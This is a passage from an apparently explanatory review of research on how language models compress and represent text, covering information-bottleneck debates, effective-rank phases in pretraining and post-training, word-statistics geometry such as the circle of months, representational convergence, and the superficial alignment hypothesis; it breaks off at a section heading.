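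Conklin points out in his companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, that training turns trillions of tokens into far smaller weights, which can't store all the text verbatim. This loss of training data is separate from complexity, which concerns how the model encodes the text it is given. A model could retain almost none of the web pages it trained on and still represent a new page in enough detail to recover it word for word.

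### Does compression explain generalisation?

The first experiments seemed to confirm the two-phase theory. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) found in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that small networks quickly gained information about the correct labels and then slowly lost information about the input. They attributed the second phase to noise in training. Once the error is small, the updates mostly reflect which examples are in each batch, so the weights change almost at random and the network loses details of the input that don't affect the answer.

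Andrew Saxe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a different activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. The original networks used tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow, more activations pile up near the two ends, where they share a bin. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so large activations don't pile up. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), the ReLU networks showed no compression phase but still generalised well.

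*Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a heated reply to the criticism: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Later results supported neither side completely. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell used improved estimates in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and found that compression doesn't require an activation function like tanh. The amount of compression varied a lot between random starting points, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marylou Gabrié and colleagues also found compression in ReLU networks when the input contained irrelevant information. Goldfeld and colleagues found evidence that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

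The original objection doesn't apply directly to OLMo 2. Soft entropy ignores the length of vectors, so growing activations can't produce compression merely by piling up in the outermost bins. The objection about generalisation still applies, because a network can generalise without this kind of compression. Finding that a capable language model compresses therefore doesn't show that compression made it capable.

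### How near the models are to the optimum

Conklin and colleagues call the larger models "optimally compressed", a label that depends on how they define the optimum. If a representation depends on the output Y only through the input X, it can't carry more information about Y (expressivity) than about X (complexity). They use the line where the two are equal as their bound. The true frontier may lie below this line, because some information about the output may be available only together with irrelevant details of the input.

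Finding the true frontier for natural language is about as hard as training a language model. The team's numerical method failed to converge for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens, so they assumed the frontier follows the straight line until the representation has captured all the available information about Y. In the largest case they could solve, that happened at an expressivity of 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. The highest complexity in any of the released models was 0.15, well below that point.

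This bound is loose, but that isn't a serious problem in itself. Any valid frontier must lie between the models and the line, so a model close to the line is at least as close to the frontier.

Short contexts are more troublesome because the rule that expressivity can't exceed complexity is only guaranteed to hold when X is everything the model has read. If X is only the current token, Z also depends on earlier tokens and could easily carry more information about the next token than about the current one, so the line is not a strict limit. Some models do appear to cross it when the context is four tokens long, which the team attributes to noise in sparse data.

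Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1 by itself. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred exactly once, each would correspond to a single vector, whether it came before or after that vector. Complexity and expressivity would then average the same set of entropies and be equal for any model, even an untrained one. Real sequences sometimes repeat, so the effect is only partial, but it could help explain why models look closer to the optimum with longer contexts. The changes over pretraining are more trustworthy because every checkpoint is measured on the same sample.

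### Compression and benchmark scores

The team also measured released models from six families and compared the results with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. These are the correlations across 47 models, with one token of context where the measure needs a context:

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
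| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

So models that kept less information about individual tokens tended to score higher, and the ratio predicted scores better than either of its parts. But the ratio accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the models' ranking. Models from the same family share data and methods, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent training runs would. As with the earlier correlation between code length and scores, a third factor such as better data could raise both the ratio and the scores. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for the number of parameters, but this can't remove differences in data.

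Preference information measures how much the directions of a model's representations depend on which of two answers to the same prompt raters preferred. It was the strongest predictor, but the preferred answers in this dataset are often also more relevant or more correct. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones will score well on both this measure and a maths test, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned human values.

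Of the two best predictors, the ratio had almost no relationship with instruction-following scores (0.07), while preference information had a moderate one (0.39).

### What post-training did to complexity

Conklin and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions in Llama and Gemma, two families whose developers release both. Post-training changed complexity very little, as expected if pretraining sets how much a model compresses and post-training mostly leaves that alone. Preference information rose consistently in Llama and Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. The team suggests that pretraining produces the broad compression and post-training edits the information within it, but leaves a fuller assessment to later work.

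This is some of the most direct support for the claim that post-training changes little, but it covers only one property, complexity. The standard complexity estimates come from web pages, where an assistant would be expected to differ less from its base model than in a conversation. Complexity is also a single number for a whole model. If post-training swapped the directions for "large" and "tiny", the number would barely change, even though the model would now represent "big" as closer to "tiny" than to "large".

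In his essay, Conklin describes a much larger change. He writes that post-training "changes the codec", because the target becomes the answer people prefer instead of the next token, and that the model's space reorganises around this new target. This could be true even if complexity stays constant, since a space can be rearranged without becoming more or less compressed. But Conklin does not measure the rearrangement in the essay, and the results for Llama and Gemma are at least as consistent with a modest change.

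### Counting the dimensions in use

Li and colleagues measured how the model's representations spread across different directions. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and recorded the final layer's vector at the last position of each text, which gives a cloud of 15,000 points. They then found the direction in which the cloud spreads out most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix, and the full list of these eigenvalues is the eigenspectrum.

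Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The effective rank, or RankMe, is

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a cloud has half its variance along one direction and a quarter along each of two others. The sum is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. The cloud counts as 2.8 dimensions rather than 3 because its variance is spread slightly unevenly. With proportions of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would count as about 1.5 dimensions, and with three equal proportions, as exactly 3.

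The second measure is the eigenspectrum decay, α, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. They roughly follow a power law, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2 it has a hundredth. A higher α therefore usually goes with a lower RankMe.

### Three phases in the geometry

Li and colleagues found three phases in the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia. In a short "warmup" phase, as the learning rate rises, the cloud of representations collapses onto a few directions. An early checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, RankMe doubles or triples. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions again and RankMe falls. The loss falls almost steadily throughout,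 so the phases are not visible in the loss curve. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model may have gone through further rounds of expansion and contraction late in pretraining.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the effective dimension of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model drops sharply, recovers and falls again late in training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a late fall in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, where RankMe declined from 520 to 484, or about 7%, over roughly the last 43,000 of 143,000 training steps. *Logic Before Language* (2026) finds a pattern consistent with the same phases in new pretraining runs, although their timing and size vary between layers.

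The phases may not form a single sequence. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* describes repeated cycles during pretraining, using a measure closely related to RankMe. Sometimes the update that lowers the loss also lowers this measure, and at other times lowering one conflicts with lowering the other.

To see what the Pythia models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared their predictions with those of a lookup method. The method finds the longest string before the current token that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever followed that string there. The string was at most five tokens long in almost nine cases out of ten, so agreement with the method mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement peaked late in the expansion phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on science questions improved through both phases, but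 accuracy on trivia questions rose sharply at about the time agreement levelled off.

The team concludes that models learn short phrases during expansion and longer-range dependencies during contraction. The trivia results could also arise because the answers are often rare names and models learn rare tokens late. RankMe correlated negatively with accuracy on the science questions, at between −0.64 and −0.89 across five sizes of Pythia. But those correlations were calculated across checkpoints from the same training run, where accuracy generally rises with time, so anything else that drifts in one direction will correlate with it. The team describes its findings as primarily correlational.

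The weaker directions remain useful after contraction. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 97% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy barely changed, at 96.6%.

### Why the space expands and then contracts

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a tiny linear model that they could analyse mathematically. The model turns each input into a feature vector and then classifies it, much as a language model's last step chooses a token. Under gradient descent, the model learns common classes before rare ones, and directions that already have a lot of variance grow fastest.

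In the first phase, the common classes separate. The feature space then expands as the model becomes more confident about these classes. The rare classes begin to separate later, when the model has too few dimensions to give each class its own, so it reuses the existing directions. The strongest direction grows fastest, so variance concentrates there and RankMe falls.

The contraction depended on having classes of unequal size and too few dimensions to place all the classes at equal distances. When all classes were equally common, the space only expanded. The same happened when the model had three dimensions for four classes, which is enough to place them at equal distances, and when the team replaced cross-entropy with squared error. Language models have both unequal classes and too few dimensions. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, for example, has 5,120 dimensions for a vocabulary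 many times larger.

These controls help the broader argument about compression because they connect the objective that minimises code length to a particular change inside a model. However, they apply to a linear model, and the mathematical analysis assumes that learning about one input doesn't affect any other, though in a real language model it constantly does.

They also suggest that "compression-seeking" is a misleading name. In the tiny model, RankMe falls because the model learns to distinguish *more* classes in limited space. Conklin and colleagues interpret a contraction in almost the opposite way, as the model no longer distinguishing inputs whose differences don't help it predict.

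### SFT and DPO expand the space, RLVR contracts it

Li and colleagues measured RankMe during the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an assistant that the Allen Institute built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RankMe rose steadily during SFT, continued to rise during DPO, and fell steadily during RLVR.

They think that SFT expands the space because the model is learning specific examples. Separately, they took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and fine-tuned them on a set of assistant conversations. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned model predicted new conversations from the same source better, but its loss on conversations from a different source levelled off or got slightly worse. This fits their explanation but tests it only indirectly, because the experiment varied the length of pretraining and not the expansion during SFT.

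Their explanation for DPO is mathematical. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a model to tell a correct example from an incorrect one, and researchers working on images had already found that such losses increase the number of dimensions in use. For RLVR, they link the contraction to less varied answers. After 2,400 steps the model beat its starting point on competition maths problems when each had 16 attempts, but lost to it when each had 256. (Whether this means that RLVR adds no new abilities is a separate dispute.)

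SFT uses the same objective as pretraining, during which the geometry both expanded and contracted. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine whether the geometry expands or contracts. The data and the model's starting state must matter too.

We can also infer little about the size of the change from its direction. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares how far different methods move the structures associated with particular behaviours. SFT moved them further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and DPO may often change behaviour while preserving more of the inherited structure. DPO is therefore grouped with SFT when measured by RankMe, but is closer to reinforcement learning when measured by distance from the base model. A developer using these two measures would get different answers about whether alignment training reorganised a model.

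Other studies examine the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the amounts by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. *GRRR* (2026) finds that both SFT and reinforcement learning leave these values almost unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees about RLVR but finds that SFT changes them markedly and rotates the main directions more than RLVR does. Neither finding contradicts Li and colleagues, because RankMe describes the representations and not the weights. Rotating a matrix so that it stretches different inputs leaves its singular values unchanged, but it can change how the resulting vectors spread out.

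### Where the two studies can and can't be compared

Both studies find early expansion and later contraction in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They use different web texts and different mathematics, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one method. A third quantity, the code length described in the earlier section on lossless compression, falls during almost all of pretraining.

| Quantity | What it uses | What a fall means |
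|---|---|---|
| Code length | The probability of each token in a text | The model predicts the text better |
| Complexity | Directions of vectors at all layers and positions, with the tokens that produced them | Vectors for different tokens are harder to tell apart |
| RankMe | Final-layer vectors at the last position of each text | Variance is concentrated in fewer directions |

Complexity and RankMe can change independently. If the vectors were shuffled so that each text received the vector of another text, the cloud would keep its shape and RankMe wouldn't change, but the vectors would carry almost no information about their texts. If a thousand tokens sat at separate points along a single line, RankMe would be 1, its lowest possible value, yet every token would be easy to identify.

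Li and colleagues also centre the cloud of representations on its average before measuring its spread, while soft entropy uses each vector's direction from the origin. If training added the same large vector to every representation, they would all point in nearly the same direction, so the complexity measured by soft entropy would fall while RankMe stayed the same.

These differences may explain why the studies disagree about the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Conklin and colleagues find it still expanding late in pretraining, while Li and colleagues place it in the compression-seeking phase. The studies differ less clearly on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Li and colleagues count it among the models that show the phases, but in their fine-tuning experiment they describe its RankMe as increasing with longer pretraining. That is closer to Conklin and colleagues' finding that the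 model failed to compress.

The results on post-training don't conflict either. The amount of information about individual tokens can stay almost constant while the vectors spread over more dimensions, as in SFT and DPO, or over fewer, as in RLVR. But Conklin and colleagues compared the finished versions of Llama and Gemma, while Li and colleagues followed Tülu through each stage. Measuring soft entropy on the Tülu checkpoints, with conversations as well as web pages, would test whether complexity holds steady while the vectors spread over more dimensions in some stages and fewer in others.

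## How word statistics produce circles and lines in a model's representations

Complexity and effective rank each reduce a model's representations to a single number, so they don't show where particular words lie. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a loop in calendar order, the vectors for historical years form a curve, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from the vector for its name. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words appear near each other in text.

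### From word counts to vectors

Their theory concerns word embeddings, a simpler ancestor of today's language models. A word embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, and learns only from how often pairs of words appear close together. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, for the 25,000 most frequent words. They gave each pair a score that closely approximates its pointwise mutual information:

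PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is how often the two words appear together, and P(i) P(j) is how often they would appear together by chance, so unrelated words score zero. The score is also how much shorter the code for one word can be when the other is known. If seeing "December" nearby makes "Christmas" eight times as likely, a predictor that has learned this needs log₂ 8 = 3 fewer bits to encode "Christmas".

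Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is close to the score for that pair of words. The solution depends on the eigenvectors of the table of scores. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word. Multiplying the table by it gives the same list, scaled by a constant called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and the words differ more along coordinates with larger eigenvalues. A model with few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

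### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that January and March score the same as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. In an imaginary table, let a month score 0.64 with itself, and let the score halve with each month of distance, down to 0.01 for months half a year apart. January's row is then

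0.64, 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32

February's row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. Each later month's row is shifted one more place. A table with this pattern is called circulant.

Now number the months from 0 for January and take the wave cos(30° × m), which is 1 in January, 0 in April and −1 in July. To multiply the table by this wave, we add up the wave's values in all twelve months, weighted by their scores with month m. The months d places before and after m have the same score, and their wave values add up to

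cos(30°(m + d)) + cos(30°(m − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) × cos(30°m)

Each such pair therefore contributes a fixed multiple of the wave's value at m. With the scores above, the total is 1.27 × cos(30°m) for every month, so the wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.27. The same argument works for the sine wave, which peaks in April. A list of twelve equal numbers is also an eigenvector, but it moves all the months by the same amount, so subtracting their average removes it. Waves with two cycles a year have an eigenvalue of only 0.63, and faster waves have lower eigenvalues still.

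After scaling, the two leading coordinates of month m are 0.46 cos(30°m) and 0.46 sin(30°m), counting January as month 0. The twelve months are therefore evenly spaced around a circle, with January at (0.46, 0), April at (0, 0.46) and July at (−0.46, 0).

Any circulant table produces waves like these. How quickly the scores fall determines the size of each wave. Wikipedia's month scores fall roughly exponentially, so the slow waves are the largest. The two-cycle wave appears in the third dimension, where it bends the circle into the shape of a Pringles crisp.

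Years don't wrap around, so their slowest wave runs from the earliest year to the latest and their vectors form an open curve. A linear probe can recover the date by adding up the waves, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. For the 48 contiguous US states, a table of scores that depend only on map distance gives slow waves across the country.

### Tests on real models

The predicted shapes closely matched both the Wikipedia embeddings and the internal representations of Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. One mismatch is that the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the word statistics for those years don't follow the usual pattern. The geometry also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors, and its strongest direction for the states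 separates one-token names from two-token names.

Karkada and colleagues then disturbed the statistics. They reset every score between two months to zero, as if months never appeared together more often than chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", whose vector also reflects its use as a verb.)

The circle survived because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, and resetting 144 cells in a table of 625 million hardly affects them.

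The limited number of dimensions probably helps preserve the seasonal pattern. In the paper's basic model, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the blanks. A thousand dimensions are too few for that, so the embeddings keep the broadest patterns, including the season. If the same holds for language models, a developer could filter out every sentence that states some regularity and the model may still learn it. But the team edited a table of word counts and didn't retrain Gemma on altered text, so the evidence for language models is that their representations closely resemble the theory's predictions.

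### Order is easier to predict than distance

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask what distances along such curves mean. They treat a feature such as "year" as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. The vectors for those values lie on a curve or surface called a representation manifold. If each value has its own vector and nearby values have nearby vectors, the manifold has the same topology as the feature, so a cycle becomes a loop and a timeline becomes a curve without branches.

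Modell and colleagues prove that, under a further assumption, lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances in the feature. The assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. The straight-line distance between two vectors may still be misleading, because the line can cut across a bend in the manifold.

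In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Later years are further apart, and the spacing fits a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of the model's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues tried this scale after an even scale had failed to fit, so it needs to be tested on other models. The result suggests that translation symmetry is only approximate for years, since exact symmetry would make all decades away from the ends of the curve look much alike.

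They also suggest a reason for the bends. Much of a network's calculation consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of coordinates on a straight line can only give a straight-line function of the year. If the curve bends through other dimensions, later layers can calculate more complicated functions of the year with a single weighted sum.

### Packing more features than dimensions

A language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how small networks do this by giving features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

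Three features can share a plane with their directions 120° apart. When only one is active, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each of the others is −0.5. A ReLU removes these false readings by setting them to zero. If two features are active at once, the reading for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. When features are independent and equally important, the networks spread their directions as evenly as the corners of a regular solid.

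But words are not independent, and Elhage and colleagues had already seen some correlated features merge. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied correlated features in real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained a small network to compress this list into a narrow layer and reconstruct it. The overlap between features, which the earlier work had treated as noise, helped the network reconstruct words. For example, "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but other words in the passage improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing the name.

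The months formed a circle in this network too. Whether such structure appeared was affected by how tightly a network had to pack its features. A network given 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle when its narrow layer had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it mostly placed features in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction. In the network trained on text, clusters of related words weakened as the layer widened, but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours shared directions because they need smaller weights in total.

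### Does compression explain the circle?

Prieto and colleagues' circles disappear when the network has enough room, while Karkada and colleagues' theorem assumes enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. These results are compatible because the models perform different tasks. A network that copies its input needs correlations only when it lacks the room to store every word separately. An embedding model has to reproduce the correlations themselves, so the circle remains however much room there is.

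Language models predict words from other words, so they too have to learn correlations. Their circles probably don't depend on a shortage of dimensions, although a shortage would affect which of the faster waves they keep.

Compression is therefore part of the explanation. Learning which words go together shortens a model's codes, and limited space favours shared directions. But whether the result is a circle or a line depends on the text, in which December leads back to January but 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. Karkada and colleagues also obtained the circle by fitting embeddings to a table with least squares, without minimising the code length of any text. This supports the idea that pretraining forms much of a model's organisation, but it weakens the claim that it does so *because* prediction is compression.

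Some geometry does not come from word statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which compass direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities to copy, yet the network learned a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. The network learned the map because the task required subtracting coordinates. Post-training that rewards correct calculations might likewise create structure that word statistics wouldn't predict, though this experiment used a very small network.

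### Do different models end up with the same geometry?

If the data determine the geometry, models trained on similar data should have similar geometry. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, claiming that as models improve, even those trained on images and those trained on text converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Its theoretical argument also involves co-occurrence. It assumes that images and text each record underlying events without loss, so the PMI table is the same for both, as *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the two tables should agree only in part.

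Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider vectors raise the score by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They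 conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry.

But which items count as "close together" depends on how many there are to choose from. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the nearest neighbours in image and text models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. With more items available, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, and also between models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but not finer detail.

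*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement extends beyond neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, and found that better language models shared more links with vision models. The trend was weaker when the links also had to match in length. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly captures the same agreement between neighbours as the old one. It also showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a global trend because it uses the best-matching pair of layers. The trend kept its direction when the layers were fixed, so Shi, Han and colleagues regard global convergence as an open question.

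The evidence in this dispute moderately supports the view that data determine geometry. Models' representations are most similar when the models learn from the same kind of data. Image and text models represent broad categories similarly, and that is where the two kinds of data overlap most. But models trained on the same kind of data often share designs and objectives, which could also make their representations similar.

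### Context changes the geometry

A word embedding has one vector for "May", whether it means the month or the verb. A language model computes a new vector for each occurrence, based on its context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the name of each month, "May" lay off the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers.

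In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the vectors for successive tokens in the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2 as points on a path. They measured the angle between each step and the next. In the middle layers, the path was much straighter for natural text than for the same tokens in random order. A straighter path may make the next token easier to predict, since the model can continue in the same direction.

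They also tested the model on a structure it couldn't have seen in pretraining, a six-by-six grid of 36 common words placed at random. The prompt was a long walk across the grid, in which each word was next to the previous one. After enough steps, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and the paths for new walks became straighter. In another version, each location had four possible words. The model learned which locations were connected, and predicted moves between pairs of words that had never followed each other in the prompt.

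Across five context lengths, the straightness of the paths had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores of neighbouring words, but that is only five data points, and both quantities grow with context length. Hosseini and colleagues didn't alter the paths to see whether predictions changed, so straightness may accompany the learning without causing it.

The pattern did not hold when the prompt consisted of examples of a task. With countries and their capitals, adding examples straightened the path through the repeated formatting before each answer, but not the path through the answers. With riddles, the path through the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different methods for different kinds of context.

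The weights stayed fixed in all these experiments. Pretraining gives a model both arrangements like the circle of months and ways of building geometry from a prompt, so measurements on one set of prompts may miss much of the geometry a model can produce. The prompt's influence also complicates comparisons between a base model and its assistant version. If only the assistant's prompts include chat formatting, some of the difference between the two models' representations may come from the formatting rather than post-training.

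## How many bits it takes to adapt a pretrained model

A prompt can make a base model behave much like an assistant without changing any weights. This is one of the older arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly selects format and style. More recent work tries to make the hypothesis precise by counting the bits an adaptation needs.

### A thousand examples, or a thousand tokens of prompt

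The hypothesis comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 of the answers. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts. The model also generally beat a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The model was weaker on safety. Its training set had 13 examples of harmful requests, and it responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

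Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their assistant versions token by token. They had the assistant write an answer, then checked at each token how highly the base model ranked the assistant's choice, given the question and the answer so far. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The larger disagreements mostly involved words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were concentrated near the start of the answer.

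Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example answers. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 from AI judges, compared with 4.44 for the official assistant version. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored slightly lower than its assistant version, 4.33 compared with 4.47. They cautioned that models may still need training for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

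The token counts understate how much post-training changed, because the base model was always continuing the assistant's text. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but", both models are likely to continue with a refusal, so changing the first few tokens can reverse the whole answer even if the two models agree on every later token.

### More examples keep helping

Both studies relied mainly on judges' ratings of open-ended answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead trained base models on one task at a time and scored them on benchmarks. Accuracy P grew roughly as a power of the number of examples D:

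P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. No such law can hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't pass 100%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 maths examples. The version trained on Zhou and colleagues' examples solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, while the maths-trained version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the first version's 84.4% of the time. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model has the abilities it appears to have.

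Post-training can also add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, and wrote questions that required knowing an event and reasoning one step further. Fine-tuning on the events raised accuracy from 12% to 37% for the base model, and from 27% to 55% for a model that had first trained on other multi-step questions. This contradicts the claim that all knowledge comes from pretraining, though 100 facts are very few compared with what pretraining supplies.

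### Task complexity

Part of this dispute is about words. If a model solves 15% of maths problems after one kind of fine-tuning and 47% after another, it isn't clear whether it already had the "capability". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace such words with a length in bits. In their definition, a task T consists of the possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches this score on average:

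C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The conditional version lets the program read a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. If the shortest program that solves 70% of the problems is a billion bits long without the model and 4,000 bits long with it, the model supplies nearly all of the billion bits. On this reading, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are complex by themselves but simple given a pretrained model.

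Because the definition includes the target score, it is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. A few thousand bits may be enough to score 70%, while 90% may require far more. But including the score also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to decide what program length is short enough or what score is high enough, so they report the whole trade-off between the two.

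### Three ways to build a short program

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers built many programs, measured each one's length and score, and kept those with the best combinations of the two. The length included the Python script and any data or weights stored with it, but not standard software libraries.

The programs that use prompts store a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and place them before each question. They compress this text by arithmetic coding, using the model's predictions. Two worked examples of 150 tokens each would take 300 bits if the model needed an average of one bit per token.

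Other programs store training examples compressed by prequential coding. They fine-tune the model on these examples as they decode them, so they don't need to store its new weights.

The third kind stores an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that modifies the model. A common type, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. The thinnest possible A and B contain 4,000 numbers each, so at 16 bits per number, the adapter for this matrix takes 128,000 bits.

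Only the finished program counts towards the length, however much work went into finding it. The team could therefore train an adapter on 395,000 maths examples and count only the adapter's bits. Prompts generally gave the best short programs, stored examples the best medium-length ones, and adapters the best long ones.

### What the programs achieved

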